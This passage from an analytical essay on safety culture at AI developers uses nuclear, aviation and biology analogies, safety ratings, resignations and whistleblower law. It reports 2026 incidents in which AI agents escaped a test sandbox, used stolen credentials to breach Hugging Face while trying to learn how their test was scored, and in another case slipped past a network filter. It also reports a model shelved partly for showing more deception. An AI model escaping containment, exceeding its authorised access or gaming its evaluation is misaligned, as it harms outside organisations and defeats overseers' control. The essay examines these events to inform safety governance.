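AI developers share some of the conditions that made this possible. There are even fewer of them than there were nuclear companies, they know each other's work, and their staff could judge whether a rival was testing its models properly. According to Kroll and colleagues, leading AI researchers can choose their employer and do move when they think a company is not serious about safety. This pressure, which the nuclear industry largely lacked, gives managers a reason to care about a bad rating.

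The conditions missing from the AI industry are at least as important. Electricity companies mostly had local monopolies, so a plant manager could show a visiting inspector everything without helping a competitor. An AI company that did the same might give away its most valuable secrets. Kroll and colleagues say that the nuclear, chemical, aviation and finance industries all came to see their survival as tied to safety, but that technology companies recognise this unevenly at best. An AI accident might even help rivals if customers blamed only the company responsible. American developers also have no shared insurer that bases premiums on their safety practices, and no regulator that licenses their models as the nuclear regulator licenses reactors. Without these, a developers' institute could still spread good practice among willing companies, but it would have little power over an unwilling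 one like the owner of Peach Bottom.

### Systems that fail whatever their culture

A more basic objection is that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful people are. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as a leading example. He thought an occasional catastrophe was a normal result of how a system is built if it is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is going on.

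He also saw a dilemma for anyone managing such a system. Because it is complex, no rule book covers every combination of faults, and the people on the spot need freedom to improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so the system also needs strict central control, which an organisation can't easily combine with that freedom.

Other researchers replied that some organisations do. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous, fast-moving work with few serious accidents. In Kroll and colleagues' summary, such organisations take small irregularities seriously, check each other's work, and investigate failures more to improve the system than to assign blame. Reason's flexible culture is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, since it moves control to the people on the spot in an emergency and back again afterwards.

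The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses, some of them caused by safety measures. The military should have been a good case for high reliability theory, because it had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, where the alarm was wired wrongly, it sent pilots running to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

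Each side can explain this record. Nobody started a nuclear war by accident, which supports the optimists, but the near misses suggest that luck played a part. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because high-reliability theorists can always attribute a failure to an organisation that was not reliable enough, and Perrow can always reply that an organisation with no failures has not been running long enough. It also matters less for policy than it might seem. A system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has a 63 per cent chance of one within a century. If a better culture cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century would fall to 10 per cent. Perrow would still be right that the system could fail, but most people would much prefer the lower risk.

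Advanced AI plausibly has both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Barkett and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped by chaining several exploits. Software can also act much faster than the people supervising it. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, so a company cannot rely on testing its model and its safeguards separately.

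Perrow advised abandoning the technologies whose accidents would be worst, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and redesigning or restricting others. Developers control some of the coupling in their own systems. They can release a model to a small group first, make agents wait for approval before certain actions, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly. These measures give people time to notice a fault before it spreads, but they also slow the product or delay its release, so their adoption depends on whether a company's managers will accept a delay.

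## Safety culture inside the leading AI companies

People who rate the safety culture of AI companies rely mostly on published policies and what the companies choose to tell them. Their grades are a useful start, but accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provided better evidence, because both companies had to choose between care and speed.

### Grades for written policies

After a summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, policies describing how a company will find and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied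 the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

This scheme places risk culture under governance, together with audit, board oversight and who makes decisions. The typical company was also furthest behind the best practice in governance, with a median score of 20 per cent against 75. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Such a framework leaves managers free to set aside their own limits, as Lawrence Mulloy did at NASA when he waived his own launch constraint six times.

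This method is limited because it grades documents. A company could work carefully without writing much down, or describe excellent procedures that its staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues also gave companies credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality. The law may distort the documents further, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

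The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, assesses more than companies' policies. For the July 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the closest of the six areas to culture, the highest grade was a single B, and four companies got Fs. No company got more than a D+ for preparing for existential threats.

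Some of the low grades may reflect a failure to answer the survey as much as carelessness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and all four finished in the bottom half. Mistral also objects that the index does not suit companies that publish their models for anyone to modify. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

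A good rank does not mean that a company is improving either. The Korean journalist 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that the institute found that the four companies with the highest grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had promised to stop development.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

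In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A swarm of them escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, where they looked for information they needed for their task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to help investigate. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

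The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

A careful organisation would investigate tens of thousands of messages between supposedly isolated agents. But engineers can't report messages they haven't seen, so a company full of outspoken ones would have done no better if none of them was looking at the message board. With 1,200 agents working at once, people probably need software to monitor them, so this part of a safety culture depends on tools as well as attitudes.

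OpenAI's response was better. It and METR both published their findings in late August. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so publication alone is weak evidence of openness. Inviting METR to investigate is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could have investigated alone and kept much more control over what became public.

### Stopping before and after the harm

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

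At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

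OpenAI stopped twice more in September:

| What the company stopped | What had happened first | Did it reach anyone outside? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments, for several weeks | Models breached three organisations during tests | Yes |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Yes, though with little apparent harm |
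| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly in internal tests | No |

News agencies disagree about the third case. The Press Trust of India links that pause to the agent that reached the chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

A company should stop after an accident, and Reason's idea of a learning culture requires it. Barkett and colleagues' history of disasters shows how easily organisations carry on instead. But a company that stops only after an accident is relying on the first serious one being survivable. Stopping because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong outside the company, is a better sign of a safety culture that works.

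The table includes only one shelved release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had also performed poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception.

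OpenAI probably gave up less than it seems by shelving the model. Customers would not have liked a model that ignored instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as a safety reason. OpenAI also launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Suppose a careful company would shelve such a model 90 per cent of the time, and a careless one would do so 60 per cent of the time because it was a poor product. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI was careful should then raise that estimate to only 60 per cent. OpenAI's decision about a model that customers loved but that failed a safety test would give outsiders much stronger evidence.

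### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. He had also overseen the safety reports on twelve launches. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

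He criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing along with the systems' capabilities. He attributes the habit to temperament, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and expect to solve problems as they arise.

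Robinson, whom the AI commentator Zvi quotes at length, wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knows, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's.

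The demand for reactor engineers is much easier to meet than the demand for new science. A company could hire a dozen engineers this year and hardly notice the expense. Meeting the second demand could halt progress at the frontier for as long as the science takes, and Robinson said on The Ezra Klein Show that people do not yet know how to align AI, however hard they try. Someone could easily accept the first demand and quietly drop the second.

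OpenAI's Joshua Achiam publicly accepted much of the criticism. He called its main point, that professional safety engineering is not well enough established in AI, "substantial and correct", and described Robinson as sober and thoughtful. But he thinks the older practices worked for the models of 2025 and became inadequate only recently. Zvi replies that a company should prepare for the systems it is about to build, and that even a nuclear plant's safety standards would not be enough for superintelligence.

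An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon defends iterative deployment as "a massive success". He argues that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, regrets helping to spread the idea. He still accepts that developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this brings in revenue sooner without teaching anyone anything.

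Brundage's distinction is more useful than a verdict for or against iterative deployment. Before a launch, managers could write down what they expect to learn from real users that no test could show. If they cannot name anything, the chance to learn is a poor reason to launch early. Slower releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, however, because it happened during a test.

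Trial and error also works less well as errors become more damaging. Suppose, hypothetically, that each round of fixes halves the number of failures, but the average failure of each new generation does ten times as much damage. The expected harm then rises fivefold with every generation, even though the company keeps learning. In that case, roon could be right about the past and Robinson about the future.

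An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The events of August and September support the claim about pausing. The claim that OpenAI can safely manage its models is harder to accept, since it paused partly because agents got past its controls.

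Robinson, a witness who left in protest, acknowledges having hired a public relations firm, but he knew the company's safety reports better than almost anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that things moved too fast for him to change the company's thinking from inside. He also believes that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies, which is close to what Kroll and colleagues concluded about other industries.

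### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, and press reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says someone at the company told him in person that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too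 much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers had criticised OpenAI in public some weeks earlier without losing their jobs. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that it did not punish them for speaking out. But the company might tolerate researchers telling the public that AI is dangerous and still resent them giving an outside investigator details of a particular failure.

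A just culture, in Reason's sense, also requires that staff know which behaviour managers will punish. If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI failed this requirement even if it had good grounds to dismiss him. His former colleagues would know that a conversation with METR could get them dismissed, but not which kinds of conversation to avoid.

### Four causes of drift, tested on 2026

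Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, including nuclear power and aviation, so AI companies are probably susceptible too. The events of 2026 give a rough test of each of their four causes of drift.

Production pressure fits Robinson's description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", but it fits the autumn pauses less well, since OpenAI gave up training time during a race. The pressure seems to have been strong enough to set the normal pace but not to override a serious alarm.

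In defending iterative deployment, Roon comes close to taking false assurance from past success. After July, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer had a clean record to rely on. If drift was under way, the accidents interrupted it, but a quiet year could start it again, as happened at NASA after Challenger.

Barkett and colleagues cite departures such as that of Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, as evidence that organisational divisions block warnings at AI companies too. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" before safety. Blocked warnings are a doubtful explanation for what happened in 2026. NASA's most senior officials had never heard of the waivers for Challenger's seals, whereas OpenAI's staff aired their worries in public and the dismissed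 researchers wrote directly to the company's Safety and Security Committee. The people in charge had plenty of warnings and needed to act on them.

The last cause is the erosion of independent oversight, which Barkett and colleagues consider perhaps the most advanced of the four. The internal audit scores are good evidence that oversight is weak. But "erosion" is misleading, because AI companies have never had a strong independent regulator. Someone would have to create that oversight from scratch, which is harder than restoring it.

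The paper admits that its evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, and that the same events could show companies learning under difficult conditions. It proposes a way to tell the difference. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety and make the thresholds stricter or more precise. If they are drifting, changes should follow what competitors do and make the language more permissive.

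On this test the evidence is split. The four highest-graded companies loosened their red lines, and Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, both of which look like drift. The pauses look like learning, because they followed new information about safety. Written rules matter at least as much as what a company does in an emergency, since a pause lasts a few weeks and a weaker rule applies to every later model. A company that had learned from July should be willing to put a stricter limit in writing.

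### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who assess a company's work from within. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

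OpenAI has carried out at least part of the pledge. In October the dismissed researchers were still urging it to keep its promise. Zvi later described the company's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded" (*AI #195*) and wrote that OpenAI is allowing "at least some form" of them (*AI #197*). This wording suggests they have less access than "embedded" implies. Amodei has meanwhile published a second essay that proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic has already taken towards those proposals.

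Barkett and colleagues set a higher standard for outside evaluators, who should have access without needing the developer's cooperation, be funded by someone else, and be able to publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes independently of both the airlines and the FAA. Evaluators invited by a company do not meet the condition on access, because the company can ask them to leave and is most likely to do so when they have found a problem that would cost it money.

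Invited evaluators could catch problems that an outside board would learn about only after an accident. METR pieced together the agents' message board weeks after the attack, and an evaluator who could read the logs during the test might have noticed it in time. The evaluator would still need staff to explain the logs and suggest where else to look. OpenAI's engineers may hesitate to help after Korbak's dismissal, whatever the true reason for the dismissal. The company could reassure them by publishing exactly what staff may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the management chain decide any dispute.

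## Professional norms: codes, licences and refusal to take part

An engineer who tells an evaluator about a fault that managers would rather keep quiet needs backing from outside the company. In older occupations, that backing often comes from the profession. A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of an occupation expect of each other, whoever employs them. Unlike a company's safety culture, it stays with people when they change jobs, and a new chief executive cannot abolish it.

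### How a norm withstands an employer

Suppose a construction company wants a structural engineer to approve a bridge with supports that are too thin. American law generally requires a licensed engineer to put a personal seal on such plans. If the engineer refuses, the company can look for someone else, but a replacement will be hard to find. Other engineers had similar training, so they will probably see the same fault. Their colleagues would think badly of them for approving it. A state board could also take away their licence, as Missouri's board did to two engineers after walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. If no engineer will seal the plans, the company cannot legally build from them.

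If each engineer has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to work on a careless deployment, a company that asks five of them has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one who will. If fear of losing a licence lowers each engineer's chance of agreeing to 1 per cent, the company's chance falls to 5 per cent. A norm of refusal therefore has to hold among nearly all the people a company could hire.

| | Medicine | Engineering | AI development |
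|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Medical school and supervised practice | Degree, exams and supervised work, for a licence | None required |
| Peer judgement | Colleagues review each other's cases | Colleagues review each other's designs | Strong on technical skill, unsettled on safety |
| Power to exclude | Licensing boards | Licensing boards, for licensed engineers only | None |
| Legal backing for refusal | Only licensed doctors may practise | Only licensed engineers may seal certain plans | No task needs a licensed person's approval |

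The engineering column describes engineers who build bridges better than those who design products. Most American engineers in manufacturing need no licence, so their employers can overrule or replace them more easily. AI researchers are in a similar position. Peer judgement is the only item in the column that they clearly have, and even that may not favour caution. In the Reuters report *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, Seetharaman writes that employees told the nonprofit Palisade Research in video testimony that AI companies value people who build new models more than people who urge restraint.

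### Testing a code of ethics

Computing already has a code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted in 1972 and updated in 2018. Members must follow it, but AI companies do not require membership, so expulsion would not end anyone's career.

In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code affects people's decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions that developers had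 posted online. In one situation, they chose between copying data onto a personal drive to finish the work at home and staying late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced pollution only during official tests. Among the professionals, 43 per cent of those who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. Because the groups were small, the code's true effect could be anything from a fall in willingness of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24, so a modest benefit remains possible.

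The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment did not compare the code with saying nothing about ethics. It measured intentions, and nobody faced a real manager or risked their job. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which codes reduced unethical choices, and a couple in which they did not.

Knowing about a news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may simply be more careful, but teaching AI researchers about particular accidents would take little effort to try. Knowing right from wrong was not enough at Volkswagen, where engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

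TIME's essay *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" to give AI engineers the sense of shared purpose that doctors have. The experiment gives little reason to expect an oath's words alone to have much effect. Doctors also know that they can lose the right to practise for serious misconduct.

### Licences and malpractice

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma wants AI engineers to face a similar penalty. Sharma (2025) argues that the main problem is engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Under her proposal, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would also write technical standards for each field and police their own profession. An engineer pressed to skip a test could then answer that skipping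 it might end their career.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, also a law professor, considers whether courts should judge AI developers' mistakes by a malpractice standard. Courts usually compare a defendant with a reasonable person, but they judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of competent members of the profession. Choi builds on the case for applying this standard to ordinary software in *Software as a Profession* (2020). The standard suits work on which experts disagree, because it allows several accepted methods. For now, Choi prefers strict liability, as does a reviewer on the legal site Jotwell. Apart from its effect on damages, a malpractice standard would turn the profession's habits into a legal test. That would help if the habits were good, but if every company tested too little, a developer who did the same could meet the standard.

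Both proposals depend on professionals agreeing on good practice. Choi points out in Lawfare that people have long tried to define "reasonable" software development without success, and that there is little evidence that any one approach is obviously safer. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk, because nobody knows how to align a very capable system, so no examiner can test candidates on it.

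The security expert Bruce Schneier likewise doubts that licensing is feasible today. A reader commenting on his *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) adds that doctors and lawyers are spread out and visible to the public, while AI designers are concentrated in a few places and have incentives to work in secret.

Sharma's proposal may also target the wrong group for this purpose. It would cover many people who build ordinary products, but it might miss an unreleased model that a company uses on its own code. A narrower rule could require a licensed person to sign off on every frontier deployment, internal or external, with the right to refuse. This would copy the strongest feature of the bridge example. It would still need an agreed standard, because otherwise a company could keep asking different licensed people until one agreed to sign.

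### Two cases from biology

In the 1970s, biologists postponed some risky experiments even though no licence or law required them to. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

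Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous ones stayed off limits. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

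The pause had favourable conditions, since it lasted only seven months and named particular experiments, few laboratories could do the work, and nobody had a product to sell. Competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had called such births irresponsible in 2015, while safety and public consent remained unsettled. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but neither response could undo the edits. He had told several American scientists about his plans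 beforehand, and although some objected in private, none raised the alarm publicly. He also cited in his support a 2017 report by the American National Academies, which allowed for such births under strict conditions, and a determined person can more easily interpret a conditional norm in their own favour than an unconditional one.

Asilomar suggests that a few AI developers could pause a precisely defined activity, such as letting AI systems train their successors without human review. But they would give up far more money than the biologists did, and their work is harder for rivals to see. He Jiankui's case shows that condemnation comes too late when nobody can reverse the harm, as when a model's weights are already public.

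Breaches of professional norms should be harder to hide in AI in one respect, because building a frontier model takes hundreds of people, whereas He needed only a small team. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project that breaks a norm, a team of ten has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and a team of 200 has an 87 per cent chance. This assumes that people decide independently, but a company that hired only enthusiasts could have 200 staff who all stayed silent.

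### What AI staff have asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected to lose valuable shares for refusing to promise OpenAI that he would not criticise it. OpenAI withdrew the threat to former employees' shares after press reports about it, shortly before the letter appeared. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely.

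A letter in early 2026 came closer to the bridge engineer's refusal. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies had signed the letter, which urged their employers to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon. Staff at one company can refuse effectively only if staff at its competitors also refuse.

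*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, has far more support than the appeal by Berg and his colleagues, but its request is weaker. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists, including themselves, to stop certain experiments. The AI employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and they do not promise to stop anything. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

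The statement had support from leaders at the signatories' own companies. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's endorsement. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day.

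John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That is useful because a researcher who wants to slow down is more likely to say so after learning that rivals' staff want the same. Schulman also wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

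Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a more direct refusal. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Zvi notes that in November he pledged to donate his shares in the company, which makes it harder to argue that he has a financial motive.

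Some of the current and former researchers in Palisade's videos went further than the July statement and wanted companies to slow down regardless of what their competitors did. Seetharaman adds that the speakers insisted their fears were sincere and not a marketing strategy. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2024 letter, put the risk of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

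These efforts changed public debate more than the companies. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that former insiders testified to the New York City Council in October, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention but attribute part of it to company leaders' own calls for a slowdown.

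The companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators came within days of Coxon's resignation, but also after a summer of accidents, so staff can claim only part of the credit. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help pace development. This at least responds to the request for technical tools in the July statement. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November.

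Criticism of Anthropic's draft federal AI law was another partial success. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objects that only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt a model's training, that each order would have expired after 45 days, and that states would have lost many of their own powers. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about states. When Wiblin wrote, the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt training.

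### Channels for warnings

Employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and the legal think tank LawAI argues that a ban on retaliation would encourage them to report it. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can take a serious risk with a new model without breaking any law.

Newer laws address part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The protection applies only to staff whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. It covers reports to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, so a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR might not qualify. California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous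 internal reporting channel. Longterm Wiki also lists a bipartisan bill that US senators introduced in May 2025 and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which provides protection from August 2026.

Companies' own policies could cover what the law leaves out, if staff trust them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic did not. In the institute's survey, xAI said that it had an unpublished policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

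Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy the next month. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, it covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic drops a promise from the framework, staff can no longer use the whistleblowing policy to report breaches of that promise. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has also updated its policy.

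None of the six companies in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes the outcomes of the reports it receives, so an engineer cannot find out whether earlier warnings led to anything or what happened to the people who gave them. Without that information, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is a discouraging example. Wiblin says the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings, gave each a different reason, and later referred to a larger breach of trust without explaining it.

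### When careful people leave

Resigning over safety can make a company more dangerous. The people who worry most about safety are the most likely to leave, and their replacements join after hearing those concerns. If this happens repeatedly, the people who saw the least reason to leave will make the decisions about the riskiest models.

A resignation's effect on everyone else depends on what it changes at other developers. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic careless deployment, and resignations raise one developer's chance to 3 per cent. The total risk stays the same if the publicity leads each of the other four to cut its own chance by about an eighth, to 1.75 per cent. A famous resignation might achieve this or lead to a law that binds all five, but a quiet one almost certainly would not. Someone who intends to leave over safety therefore does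 more good by publicly explaining why.

The effect of quitting also depends on where the person goes. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. Such moves may concentrate careful people at the companies that need them least, because the first person to read a company's test logs adds more safety than the tenth. On the other hand, Wiblin thinks staff pressure has worked partly because companies fear that their employees will start to see them as villains and that hiring will suffer.

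That fear depends on skilled people being scarce. Researchers who leave also slow a company down directly if it cannot replace their work. But Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. A company that could do its research with AI systems would lose much less when a researcher left. A law requiring a licensed person's signature would preserve some of the power to refuse, and staff have more influence over whether lawmakers pass one while their employers still need them.

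## Legal liability as a source of care

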